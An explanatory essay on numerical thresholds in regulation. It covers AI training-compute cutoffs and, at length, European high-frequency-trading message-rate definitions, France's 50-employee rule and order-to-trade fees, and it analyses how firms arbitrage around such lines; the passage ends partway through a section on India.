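# Numerical Thresholds in AI Regulation and Arbitrage Around Them: Lessons from High-Frequency Trading Rules

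## What is a quantitative threshold, and what counts as arbitrage around one?

A quantitative threshold, or bright line, is a number that by itself determines whether a rule applies. Voting ages work this way, and so do many business regulations, such as those that impose duties on a company only once it employs 50 people. Lawmakers have recently applied this method to artificial intelligence, and several rules now cover a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. A developer who knows the figure can plan around it, so the value of such a rule depends partly on how developers respond. AI thresholds are too new to have much of a record, but financial regulators have a longer one, mainly from their attempts to define high-frequency trading, a very fast form of automated trading, using numerical criteria.

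### Numbers and descriptions

Every rule needs a scope, which defines the firms, activities or products it covers. A duty to test trading software makes sense for a firm whose programs send thousands of orders a second, but little sense for a pension fund that buys shares twice a month.

A lawmaker can describe the firms a rule should cover ("firms whose trading depends on speed") and leave an official or a court to judge which ones fit, an approach called principles-based scoping. Or the lawmaker can set a numerical threshold, such as a million orders a day, and let the count decide. The count is then a proxy for the risk that the rule is about. Proxies are easy to check, and a firm can work out in advance whether the rule covers it. But a firm may find a way to lower its count without reducing the risk. That is harder to do against a description, because the person judging can look at everything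 the firm does, though firms are then less certain whether the rule covers them.

High-frequency trading shows why regulators use numerical thresholds. An exchange today is a computer that keeps a list of offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to the list by sending an order, which stays there until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. High-frequency traders use their own money, hold each position briefly and make a small profit on each of very many trades. Gomber and Haferkorn (2013), in *High-Frequency-Trading*, explain that these traders change and delete so many orders because the market price keeps moving, and whoever first accepts an order at an outdated price profits at the expense of the trader who sent it. Because speed decides who profits, traders pay to place their computers beside the exchange's own (co-location). Gomber and Haferkorn estimate that this saves a London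 firm trading in Frankfurt about 7 milliseconds.

High-frequency trading is easy to recognise but hard to define precisely. Gomber and Haferkorn report that European exchange operators put its share of trading at 13% to 40%, while the traders themselves put it at 30% to over 40%. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Significance and impact of high-frequency trading in the German capital market* (2016) cites a study by the EU's securities regulator that found it made up 24% to 43% of share trading by volume, and 58% to 76% of all orders, depending on the definition. The choice of definition therefore determines how much of the market a rule covers. The EU's legal definition combines fast infrastructure, trading without human intervention and a high message rate (the number of orders, quotes and cancellations a trader sends in a given time).

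AI thresholds usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal values, often billions of them, until its outputs improve, and each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Some AI laws set their threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about twelve days to reach 10^25. Lawmakers use training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because developers can estimate it before training starts. However, no single operation is dangerous, just as no single cancelled order harms a market, so the counts used in both fields are only proxies for harm.

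### Five ways to respond to a threshold

Imagine a rule that places duties on any trading firm that sends more than 1,000,000 orders a day, and a firm that sends 1,050,000.

The firm can trade less. Its order count then falls because its activity has fallen, which also removes whatever danger the lawmaker saw in the extra orders. The rule has therefore achieved part of its purpose, even though the firm never performs any duty under it.

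The firm can split the activity among entities by passing 60,000 of its orders to a sister company with the same owner and software. The exchange receives the same orders as before, but each company is now below the threshold.

The firm can also change how its activity is measured while trading in essentially the same way. If the rule counts new orders but not amendments, the firm can amend existing orders instead of canceling them and sending new ones, which may be entirely legal. It could also report a false number, but that is evasion and breaks the law.

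A firm that moves to another jurisdiction drops out of the regulator's count altogether. Palan's *Decoding Jurisdictional Arbitrage* (2025) describes this as exploiting mismatches between the legal systems of sovereign states. How to classify the move depends on what the firm does next. If it keeps trading in the same market from a new address, the risk remains in that market.

Finally, the firm can lobby to have the number raised to 2,000,000.

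The literature does not settle which of these responses count as arbitrage. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on what the term covers and complains that some writers apply it to all legal avoidance. The most useful definition for thresholds comes from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, whom Partnoy (2019) quotes in *The Law of Two Prices*. Fleischer defines arbitrage as exploiting a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment. Splitting, remeasuring, and relocating with the business intact all fit this definition because they change the treatment but not the substance. Trading less does not fit, because the substance shrinks along with the count. Lobbying may get the firm the same result as arbitrage, but it is politics, because it changes the law rather than the firm's conduct and does so in public,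 where opponents can respond.

Threshold arbitrage means changing the quantity a rule measures so that the rule no longer applies, while keeping the regulated activity and its risk. A borderline case is a firm that really does send fewer orders, but drops only the harmless ones and keeps every order that could disturb a market. This counts as arbitrage because the risk has not fallen, even though it looks just like restraint from outside.

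### When avoidance pays

Partnoy gives the general principle: rational market participants go on with regulatory arbitrage until its expected costs outweigh its expected benefits. For a single firm at a threshold, this becomes a comparison of three quantities. Let C be the cost of complying, A the cost of avoiding the threshold, and E the expected penalty for evasion, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. The firm avoids the threshold when

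C > A + E.

Legal fees are only one limit on regulatory arbitrage. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) repeats Fleischer's list of constraints, which includes the law itself, transaction costs, professional and ethical scruples, and political exposure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a second firm under the million-order rule sends 5,500,000 orders a day. Both firms consider splitting. Each sister company costs €150,000 a year to run, and the fine for a sham split is €1,000,000. The smaller firm would need one sister company and the larger firm five, and a regulator is more likely to notice six near-identical traders with one owner than two.

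| Yearly figures | Firm just above the line (1,050,000 orders) | Firm far above it (5,500,000 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Sister companies needed | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of avoiding (A) | €150,000 | €750,000 |
| Chance of being caught | 10% | 40% |
| Expected penalty (E) | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| A + E | €250,000 | €1,150,000 |

The smaller firm saves €150,000 a year by splitting. The larger one would lose €550,000 by it, and complies.

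This is why we should expect avoidance mainly near the threshold, but only if avoidance gets more expensive the further a firm is from it. Suppose both firms could legally move abroad for a flat €500,000 a year. The smaller firm would have no reason to go, but the larger firm would leave to avoid its €600,000 bill. A cheap exit at a flat price appeals most to the biggest firms, which is the opposite of what the table suggests.

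### Bunching at 49 employees

If many firms are in the position of the smaller one, they should cluster just below the line. Economists call this bunching and have studied it closely in France, where many duties have begun at 50 employees. A firm of that size had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget) and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and send the administration detailed monthly reports on its labour contracts. Collective dismissals also became more expensive. Most of the burden falls on managers' time, so its cost does not appear on an invoice.

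Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, inferred the cost from firms' behavior. In most countries the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Using tax records that cover all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with their main estimate on manufacturers in 2000, they found that the line broke at 50 employees. Firms bunched at or just under 49, leaving a gap just above. After the gap the line resumed at the same slope but lower down, as if every firm subject to the duties employed somewhat fewer people than it otherwise would.

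They calculated from the size of these breaks that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The break-even point was about 59 employees, so a firm that would have settled below that size under the duties made more profit by stopping at 49. Staying small is legal, so E is zero here and A is the profit on the growth the firm gives up. The model's estimate of what the duties cost a 59-person firm, about €13,900 a year, is fairly close to the extra profit that company accounts show for firms of that size compared with 49-person firms, about €13,500. Of firms with exactly 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 the next year, against 4% of firms with 47. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

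On this reading, French firms were actually staying small, which is not arbitrage under the definition above. But firms reported these headcounts themselves on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the headcounts by the same definition from payroll records, which are much harder to fake, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer staff than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped among firms with 50 staff, by two among firms with 51, and so on, which shows that firms were under-reporting by just enough to declare 49.

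Underreporting size also works. The share of firms with a works council rises from around 25% to 60% as declared size passes 49, but barely changes as real size does. Askenazy and colleagues attribute this to how little firms risk by misreporting. A false figure carries no tax penalty, and labour inspectors use other definitions of firm size. Yet the declared figure is often the only one available to unions looking for firms without a council. In the condition above, A and E are both close to zero.

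Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it drove their result. France had 2,190 inspectors checking on firms, and investment per worker and hours worked also rose near the threshold, which firms had no reason to invent. The researchers also got similar estimates from payroll data, because their 2.3% tax estimate depends mostly on the downward shift in the firm-size distribution above 50 employees and much less on the spike at 49. This defence gives some support to the tax estimate but none to the spike.

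A later official study supports the sceptics on the spike but still finds a smaller effect. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, written for the French government's policy-analysis body, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50 in the 2018 tax returns, but found no marked anomaly in payroll data for the same firms. They trust the payroll data because the headcount box on the tax return is optional, unverified and blank on a third of returns. They did find a modest surplus of firms with 30 to 49 employees, about 4,370 a year on average, compared with the number a power law predicts. That figure assumes that firm sizes would follow the power law without the rule, and they caution that other causes could make them depart from it.

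They also looked for legal workarounds, such as creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines, and using trainees and apprentices, who do not count towards the total. They found no sign of any of these. Splitting a company may fail because a French court can declare several companies a single "economic and social unit" and add their staff together. This is close to an anti-evasion clause, a provision that treats arrangements made to stay under a line as if they were over it.

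The cluster of French firms at 49 employees mostly reflects a change in how firms measure their size, much of it unlawful. The real effect on growth is mild, uncertain and spread over a wider range of firm sizes. A spike in a self-reported number shows that firms care about the threshold, but a regulator cannot tell from the spike which of the five responses produced it.

The spike still became part of the case for relaxing the rule, even though it reflected headcounts that employers had under-reported to avoid it. In HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*, the small-business lobby CGPME cited 1,600 firms with 49 employees against 600 with 50 as proof that companies were refusing to grow. A 2019 law then softened the thresholds, so that a firm counts as having crossed one only after five consecutive years above it. The law's supporters cited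 cost estimates like the one by Garicano and colleagues, according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022).

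## How did European regulators put a number on high-frequency trading?

Lawmakers in Germany and the EU defined high-frequency trading without giving a number, so regulators had to set one afterwards. Germany's supervisor chose 75,000 messages a day. The EU settled on 2 messages a second in one instrument or 4 across a whole exchange, after a consultation in which many respondents disliked every option.

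### Germany's 75,000 messages a day

Germany's parliament passed the High-frequency Trading Act in February 2013, and it took effect on 15 May. The Act targeted firms that traded only with their own money, some of which had needed no licence because they served no clients. It widened the legal definition of proprietary trading to include these firms if they used a "high-frequency algorithmic trading technique". They then needed authorisation from BaFin, the German financial supervisor, and had to meet its capital, reporting and organisational requirements. Continuing to trade without authorisation became a criminal offence.

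BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) lists three characteristics of high-frequency trading: infrastructure intended to minimise delay, systems that decide on orders without human intervention, and "high intra-day message rates". BaFin put figures on them in its guidance, *Frequently asked questions (FAQs) relating to the Highfrequency Trading Act* (2014). A firm must meet all three criteria to fall under the Act.

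BaFin presumes that a firm is using its infrastructure to minimise delay if its server is directly beside the exchange's matching engine (the computer that pairs buyers with sellers) and its connection carries 10 gigabits per second. It presumes the opposite if the server is in another town. To meet the automation criterion, the system itself must decide to create, route or execute an order. Software that only alerts a trader when a price crosses its moving average does not qualify.

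A message rate is high if the firm averages at least 75,000 messages per trading day on one trading venue (an exchange or similar platform). BaFin counts each new order or quote, each successful change and each successful deletion. Each order in a bundle counts separately. BaFin does not count messages that come from a technical process outside the trader's influence, such as matches.

BaFin closed the most obvious loophole in its message count by including amendments, but a smaller one remains. Changing a price by amending an order counts as one message, while deleting the order and sending a new one counts as two. A firm that switches from deletions to amendments therefore halves that part of its count while showing the market the same prices.

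Averaging also lets a firm send many messages on some days without crossing the threshold. Each day the firm totals its messages and takes the mean of the last 250 trading days, counting a day without messages as zero if the venue was open. BaFin refused to exempt volatile days because a yearly average already smooths them out. But a firm that sends 300,000 messages on each of 60 turbulent days, and none on the other 190, averages 72,000 and stays below the threshold. The count also runs separately for each venue, so a firm that sends 70,000 messages a day to each of four venues, or 280,000 in all, stays below it too.

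A firm had to apply for a licence as soon as it expected to cross the threshold, and no later than the day it did. If it crossed the threshold and then stopped high-frequency trading, it didn't need a licence.

### Message rates or order lifetimes

In 2014 the EU adopted MiFID II, a revision of its main financial markets law. Article 4(1)(40) repeats the three German characteristics almost word for word, again with no figure. It adds that the infrastructure must include at least one of co-location, proximity hosting (the same service from a third party), or high-speed direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders under an exchange member's trading code. A firm that uses the technique loses the exemption from authorisation that MiFID II gives to some firms dealing only on their own account, and must keep time-sequenced records of every order.

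The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for a definition that would separate high-frequency trading from slower algorithmic trading and "capture all genuine high frequency traders". ESMA put two options to the public in May 2014, which the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, summarised in *Defining High Frequency Trading* (2014).

One option followed BaFin's approach. A firm would count as a high-frequency trader if it had a server beside the matching engine or a very fast connection, and sent an average of 2 messages a second. ESMA justified the figure by arguing that messages arriving at that rate all day must come from an algorithm. That is a weak basis, because the definition already requires automation in a separate criterion, and the message rate was supposed to distinguish fast algorithms from ordinary ones.

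The other option was based on how long orders lasted. Each venue would calculate the median lifetime of the orders that traders changed or cancelled within the day. Any firm whose own median was shorter than the market's would count as a high-frequency trader.

ESMA conceded from the start that firms could circumvent the message rate fairly easily and that it would need constant review. Most respondents still preferred it because they found it simple, Germany had shown that it worked, and a firm's status depended only on its own activity. ESMA's technical advice of December 2014, reproduced in PwC's *Markets in Financial Instruments Directive II (MiFID II)* (2015), records their objections. Critics said that firms could get round the count and that technical change would make the figure obsolete. Some added that bandwidth was the wrong measure, because these traders pay for speed and need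 little capacity. Many thought 2 messages a second across a whole venue was too low, since a large bank trading hundreds of products would exceed it without trading fast.

Supporters of the lifetime test argued that it would adjust itself as markets sped up and that firms could not easily get around it. Opponents replied that a firm could raise its median by leaving orders in the book. Suppose a firm places 1,000 orders a day and cancels each within 50 milliseconds, on a venue where the median order lifetime is 5 seconds. If it also places 1,001 tiny orders a day at prices nobody is likely to accept, and cancels each after ten minutes, the median lifetime of its orders rises to ten minutes. That puts it above the venue's median without any change to its fast trading.

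The lifetime test had other faults. Some firms are always below the median, so on an exchange with no algorithms the fastest human traders would count as high-frequency traders. A firm could also enter or leave the category because its rivals had changed speed, and a big participant could change the status of others.

The consultation did not make use of a connection between the two measures. Every order that a firm adds to lengthen its median also adds messages, one when the firm enters the order and another when it cancels it. A rule covering any firm that met either test would therefore have been harder to avoid than a rule with one test. Some respondents proposed combining the tests, but only to cover firms that met both. That would have made avoidance easier, because a firm could escape the rule by staying outside whichever test was easier to avoid. ESMA pointed out that it would also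 identify fewer firms.

Respondents suggested several other measures, including the order-to-trade ratio (the number of orders a trader sends for each completed trade). ESMA declined them because venues could not observe some of them, Europe had no common ratio, and they would miss some high-frequency strategies.

### How many firms would each test have covered?

ESMA tested both ideas on real data before fixing a number, which regulators seldom do. The data covered 100 shares on 12 venues in May 2013 and 1,211 active members, counting a firm once for each venue it belonged to. ESMA had already classed 181 members as high-frequency traders, 319 as investment banks and 711 as others, based on their main business. It treated a member that met a test in even one share as a high-frequency trader in all of them.

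| Test | Members that met it | Of these, on ESMA's list of 181 | Share of value traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 messages a second in one share | 21 | 16 | 13% |
| 1 message a second | 47 | 30 | 25% |
| 1 message every 2 seconds | 72 | 40 | 33% |
| 1 message every 10 seconds | 183 | 75 | 63% |
| Order lifetime in the shortest 10% | 122 | 61 | 16% |
| Order lifetime in the shortest 20% | 216 | 84 | 31% |
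| Order lifetime in the shortest 40% | 438 | 145 | 59% |
| Order lifetime below the median | 565 | 153 | 78% |

At a threshold of 2 messages a second, most of the members the test identified were on ESMA's list, but it missed 165 of the 181 listed. The median-lifetime test found 153 of the listed members, along with 412 that were not listed. Lowering the message threshold to one every ten seconds did not solve the problem. 183 members then met the test, about as many as ESMA had listed, but only 75 of them were on the list.

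ESMA drew up its list from company websites, press articles and industry events, and left out the high-frequency desks of investment banks, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct classifications. The sample contained only 100 shares, so it missed any member that sent 2 messages a second only in other shares. The figure of 21 is therefore too low for the market as a whole.

An ESMA study of the same data, *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), estimated that high-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of value traded, the range the Bundesbank later cited. The lower figure is the combined trading of 20 specialist firms, out of 394 trading groups. The higher figure counts all of a firm's trading in a share if the quickest tenth of its order changes and cancellations in that share took less than 100 milliseconds.

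Investment banks explain most of the gap. They accounted for 61% of value traded, and the lifetime method classed about a third of their trading as high-frequency, while the list of specialists excluded all of it. On the Spanish exchange, the list gave a share of zero because no specialist was a direct member, while the lifetime method gave 32%. Shortening the lifetime method's cut-off from 100 to 50 milliseconds lowers the overall share to 37%, and lengthening it to 500 raises the share to 60%.

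High-frequency trading made up 13%, 24%, 43% or 78% of value traded in the same shares in the same month, depending on which of four plausible definitions one applies. Bouveret and colleagues presented 24% and 43% as likely lower and upper bounds and acknowledged that no single method captures the activity exactly.

Their data also cover the periods just before and after the German Act took effect. On Deutsche Börse, the specialists' share of value fell from 23% to 19% between the two periods, while the share measured by order lifetime rose from 34% to 36%. Neither change is strong evidence for or against avoidance, because BaFin did not start the count towards 75,000 until November 2013 and the comparison covers only two weeks on each side.

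### The three final options and Article 19

ESMA ended its December 2014 advice with three options. A firm would have a high message rate if it averaged

- more than 2 messages a second in any one liquid instrument;
- at least 2 a second in one instrument, or at least 4 a second across all instruments on a venue; or
- an order lifetime well below the venue's median, with the cut-off somewhere between the shortest 20% and the shortest 40%.

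It recommended none of them over the others. FIA's *Algorithmic and High Frequency Trading* (2015) noted that this left the choice to the Commission.

ESMA added the venue-wide threshold of 4 messages a second so that firms could not avoid the single-instrument test by spreading their activity across instruments. Under that test alone, a firm could send 60,000 messages a day in each of 100 shares, six million in all, and stay below 2 a second in each. The venue-wide threshold affects only firms active in three or more instruments, since two instruments that are each below 2 a second add up to less than 4.

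The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a set of detailed rules under MiFID II, adopted this option. It was the only one of the three that ESMA had been unable to test, because doing so would have required every participant's data on every venue. ESMA had also warned that a venue-wide figure might need to vary with the number of liquid instruments. Article 19 sets it at 4 messages a second for every venue. A firm reaches that rate by sending one message per share every two and a half seconds on a venue with 10 liquid shares, or about every two minutes on a venue with 500.

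The German and EU figures below are yearly averages, which a firm may exceed on any given day. BaFin takes the mean of the last 250 trading days. Article 19 also refers to an average and requires venues to base their estimates for firms on the preceding 12 months. It does not specify how to treat days without messages. BaFin counts them as zeros, as ESMA's 2014 proposal would have done.

Over an 8.5-hour trading session (30,600 seconds), Germany's threshold of 75,000 messages a day averages about 2.45 a second. The EU thresholds of 2 messages a second in one instrument and 4 a second across the venue equal 61,200 and 122,400 messages a day. In its 2014 consultation, ESMA equated 2 messages a second with 75,000 a day, which is correct only for a session of nearly ten and a half hours.

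Neither rule is always stricter than the other. The table assumes each firm trades on its own account and meets the other two criteria.

| Average messages per trading day on one venue | German rule (75,000) | EU rule (61,200 or 122,400) |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000, all in one liquid share | Not covered | Covered by the instrument test |
| 5,000 in each of 20 liquid shares (100,000) | Covered | Not covered |
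| 60,000 in each of 3 liquid shares (180,000) | Covered | Covered by the venue test |
| 200,000, all in shares without a liquid market | Covered | Not covered |

The last row follows from Article 19, which counts only messages in instruments that have a liquid market. ESMA recommended this limit for a first phase, partly to avoid classifying slow traders in quiet markets as fast.

Article 19 also counts only messages sent for trading on a firm's own account, including market making (continuously offering both to buy and to sell). This gives firms a reason to arrange their trades so that they formally belong to somebody else. The Commission anticipated this and added an anti-evasion clause, which also counts messages from other techniques if the firm has structured its execution to avoid trading on its own account. A firm that provides direct electronic access excludes its clients' messages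 from its own total.

Firms do most of the checking themselves. ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017), a published answer to a question from the market, tells them to review their activity at least monthly. They may ask venues for estimates, but these include only the messages that the firm has flagged as algorithmic, and the firm remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. French employers similarly report their own headcounts, but an exchange receives every message and could compare its records with the firm's flags, whereas a tax office does not see who comes to work.

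A firm that crosses the threshold in one instrument on one venue counts as a high-frequency trader throughout the EU. Most respondents had opposed this in 2014, arguing that a firm might trade fast in shares and slowly in bonds. ESMA answered that under MiFID II a firm either is a high-frequency trader or is not.

### Did the definition cover too much?

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, is on the opposite side of politics from the banks and brokers, but it also thought the numbers were too low. In *How Europe failed to regulate high frequency trading*, which draws on a blog post by the campaign group Finance Watch, SOMO objected that the definition would count over 90% of all financial traders as high-frequency traders. It argued that this helped the fast firms, because politicians would never pass a strict rule that also hit ordinary dealers. The European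 Parliament could not fix the definition because it could only accept or reject the whole package of rules.

The argument is good, and the history of France's 50-employee rule shows how broad opposition to a threshold can form. But SOMO gives no calculation for the 90%, and later data do not support it as a share of firms. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) found that typically 42% to 60% of members on the largest venues had notified regulators of any algorithmic trading, and high-frequency traders are a subset of those. Notifications may miss some firms, as ESMA acknowledged, but hardly enough to bring the figure to 90%.

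ESMA collected data from 52 venues in 24 countries and found that high-frequency trading made up around 60% of share trading by value in 2018 and 2019. It found only marginal amounts in bonds, and thought their lower liquidity might be the reason.

The 60% figure is not directly comparable with the 24% for 2013, so the two do not show that high-frequency trading more than doubled. The 2013 figure covered specialist firms in 100 sampled shares. The later one came from a much wider set of venues, after the Commission had added the untested venue-wide rate and after several more years of faster trading. Nobody has separated these effects. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 13% from ESMA's trial of the single-instrument test either, though a gap that wide does suggest that the trial was a poor guide to how the final rule would work.

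### Why ESMA kept the numbers in 2021

In December 2020, ESMA reopened the question in a consultation. Traders could by then buy ever faster execution, and ESMA asked whether a fixed message rate was still a relevant criterion or whether another approach would be better.

About half of those who answered were broadly satisfied with the definition. Some of the rest wanted higher figures, and others wanted to measure delay and bandwidth directly, with regular updates. Opponents of updating said a moving threshold would leave firms unsure of their status. One group wanted to exclude market makers and trades that hedge client business. Another objected to counting only own-account trading, arguing that the technology is no safer when a firm uses it for a client. Several respondents found it increasingly hard to tell high-frequency traders from other algorithmic traders, and some suggested abolishing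 the category.

ESMA proposed no change to the definition or to the way of calculating the rate. It said that few respondents wanted to amend the definition in MiFID II, that their proposals for the message rate often contradicted each other, and that experience with the rule had not supplied sufficient grounds for a revision. It also valued a clear and precise definition that regulators in every member state could apply in the same way. These reasons support keeping the number but do not show that it picks out the right firms, and ESMA did not support its decision by repeating the 2014 trial.

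The threshold also mattered less than the long argument over it suggests. National regulators told ESMA that they had authorised no firm solely because it used a high-frequency technique. This did not surprise ESMA, because a fast trader is almost always a member of an exchange or has direct electronic access to one, and in either case it already needed authorisation. For most firms, then, crossing the line mainly added a duty to keep order records in a prescribed form. C in the condition for avoidance was therefore small, and a firm had little reason to spend money on staying below 2 messages a second.

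In the same report, ESMA proposed to drop the authorisation requirement for firms that trade only on their own account through direct electronic access, unless they use a high-frequency technique. Whether those firms needed authorisation would then depend on their message rate, so they would have a stronger incentive to stay under the threshold.

The figures of 2 and 4 are still in place. ESMA still refers firms to Article 19 to find out whether they count as high-frequency traders, and the United Kingdom kept both numbers when it copied the regulation into its own law after leaving the EU.

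## How did trading firms respond to numerical limits?

Much of the measured evidence on how trading firms respond to numerical limits comes from limits on the order-to-trade ratio. Exchanges in Oslo, Milan and Mumbai charged a fee above a certain number of orders per trade, and economists compared trading before and after the fees were introduced. France and Italy also taxed cancelled orders above a certain share. Firms that crossed these limits had to pay but did not need a licence, whereas crossing the German message rate would have required one, so the results are only a partial guide to licensing thresholds.

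### Oslo's fee above 70 orders per trade

In May 2012 the Oslo Stock Exchange announced that from 1 September it would charge traders who sent more than 70 orders for each one that led to a trade. The fee was 0.05 Norwegian kroner per message above the limit, counted over a month. A trader with 1,000 executed orders and 100,000 counted messages would owe 1,500 kroner, or about €200. The exchange objected that traders could send messages for free while everybody paid for the extra computers and bandwidth.

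When counting messages for the ratio, the exchange left out orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second and amendments that improved an order's price or volume. It also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, because traders could otherwise have lowered the ratio by making many tiny trades.

Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, used the exchange's records to calculate a ratio for each trader in each share. In May 2012, 64 of 2,375 trader-share pairs had a ratio above 50, and the highest was 944. By September, the ratio in those 64 pairs had fallen by 36% on average. The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid the fee.

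The 36% probably overstates the response. The researchers picked the 64 cases because their ratios were high in one month, and unusually high ratios tend to fall back even without a fee. Ratios in the other cases rose by 54% on average, which fits that pattern. A better test compares shares that had high ratios early in the year with shares that did not. Ratios in the first group fell by about 11 more orders per trade, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also counted all messages, including those the exchange ignored, so some traders with high ratios may never have owed a fee.

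Jørgensen and colleagues found that Oslo's fee had no significant effect on the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), depth (the amount on offer at those prices) or volatility. Trading did not move to rival exchanges that had no such fee, and Oslo's share in setting new prices stayed the same.

To the extent that traders responded, they seem to have cut the activity itself rather than moving it into exempt messages, since the researchers' ratio counts those too. The exemptions also made avoidance fairly harmless. The simplest way to keep an order from being counted was to leave it in place for more than a second, which gave other traders time to accept it, as the exchange wanted.

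### Did Milan's penalty damage the market?

Borsa Italiana, the Milan exchange, introduced its fee on 2 April 2012 at the request of CONSOB, the Italian securities regulator. CONSOB's head told the Senate that traders who suddenly cancel orders can give a misleading picture of market depth and make manipulation easier. The exchange calculated each firm's ratio of orders to trades daily and counted every order, with no exemptions. A firm paid €0.01 for each order above 100 per trade, €0.02 above 500 and €0.025 above 1,000, up to a maximum of €1,000 a day.

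The limit affected very few firms. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) cites CONSOB research showing that seven of roughly 90 member firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade before the fee. One of them averaged 1,947. Once the fee began, the exchange's average ratio of orders to trades fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and fee revenue dropped almost to zero.

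A fee of at most €1,000 a day is small for a firm that dominates trading on a national exchange. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms feared harsher measures from CONSOB if they ignored the limit. C in the condition for avoidance would then include both the fee and the expected cost of a stricter rule.

Friederich and Payne found that market depth fell sharply after Italy introduced the fee. Capelle-Blancard's *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (2015) found that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity (how easily traders can buy and sell without moving the price). Both studies compared Italian shares with foreign ones before and after the fee, but they used different data.

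| | Friederich and Payne | Capelle-Blancard |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 51 Italian, each matched with one from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands or Belgium | 100 Italian, 120 German |
| Period | Two months on each side of the fee | 2011 to 2013 |
| Data | Order book during the day | Daily figures |
| Spread | No change | No change |
| Depth at the best prices | Down 20% | Not measured |
| Depth at the five best price levels | Down 30% | Not measured |
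| Value traded | Down about 10% | No change in large shares, down about 24% in smaller ones |

The studies agree on the spread, and Capelle-Blancard did not measure depth. His closest substitute was a liquidity ratio, the value traded for each 1% change in the daily price, which did not move significantly. That ratio cannot show whether enough shares were on offer at a given moment to fill a large order. Friederich and Payne measured this more directly and found that price movement over the ten trades after each transaction rose by about 45%, so the depth that disappeared had probably been real.

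The length of the period explains most of the remaining difference. When Capelle-Blancard used a four-month window like theirs, he also found a fall in the value traded, which vanished over the longer period. But over a longer period, other events can also affect the results. He found that Italian volatility rose after the fee and fell by a similar amount after a tax the following year, and he noted that the eurozone debt crisis had probably made Italian shares more volatile than German ones. Comparing Italian shares with German ones cannot remove the effect of a shock that hit Italy harder. Friederich and Payne extended their window to four months after the fee and got the same result, so depth fell for at least that long. Neither study shows whether it recovered later.

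Combined depth across Milan and its rivals also fell, although the rivals charged no fee and firms could have moved their orders there. Milan's share of trading fell from 81.7% to 78.7%. Friederich and Payne offer two explanations, which could both be true. The rivals may depend on prices set in Milan, or the same few firms may supply most of the orders everywhere.

The Italian firms cut their actual activity as well as their reported numbers. Some of that activity was useful to other traders, and the studies cannot show whether the firms also cut the misleading orders that worried CONSOB. Changes to the five best price levels fell by about 12%, far less than the average ratio did. A few firms with extreme ratios probably account for much of the gap.

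### Why similar fees had different effects

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions, which spare market makers. These traders change their orders constantly as prices move, so a limit that counts every order affects them first. Direct Edge, an American exchange, had the same problem when it began to penalise firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month in June 2012. It dropped the scheme three months later and told the US securities regulator that the penalty may have discouraged useful orders, such as offers at several price levels in rarely traded shares.

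India is a counterexample. On 1 October 2009, the National Stock Exchange in Mumbai introduced a fee for members with high daily ratios in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a share price. Like Milan's fee, it covered all participants and all orders. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, compared 39 shares that had futures (agreements to buy or sell at a later date) with 39 similar shares that had none, in the three months before and the three months after the fee began. The ratio in the futures averaged 26 orders per trade before the fee and fell by about 4. Depth in the futures rose by about 15%, and spreads narrowed.

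Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to who was sending the orders. Ratios fell mainly among a mixed group of private money managers and retail traders, and did not change significantly for institutions or firms trading their own money. The exchange had complained that some members' unproductive orders were delaying everyone else's. When these orders stopped, market makers lost less money to faster traders who accepted their outdated prices. A limit without exemptions can therefore help a market if the firms above it mostly send useless orders, and harm it if those firms are the main suppliers of offers. The researchers could not find good matches for most of the largest shares, so their result may not hold for the most heavily traded ones.

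The 2009 fee did not cover the ordinary share market, where the ratio for the same companies rose by about 0.3 from 1.3. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that some traders moved order-heavy strategies there. The fee thus produced both a real cut in activity and some threshold arbitrage, but their figures do not show how much of each, because the ratios divide by the number of trades in two different markets.

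### Orders inside India's exempt band

A second fee, required by India's securities regulator, SEBI, took effect on 2 July 2012. By then algorithms accounted for a large share of trading, and SEBI wanted to prevent what it called "order flooding by algos". The fee covered only algorithmic orders in derivatives. It exempted market makers and any order priced within 1% of the last trade.

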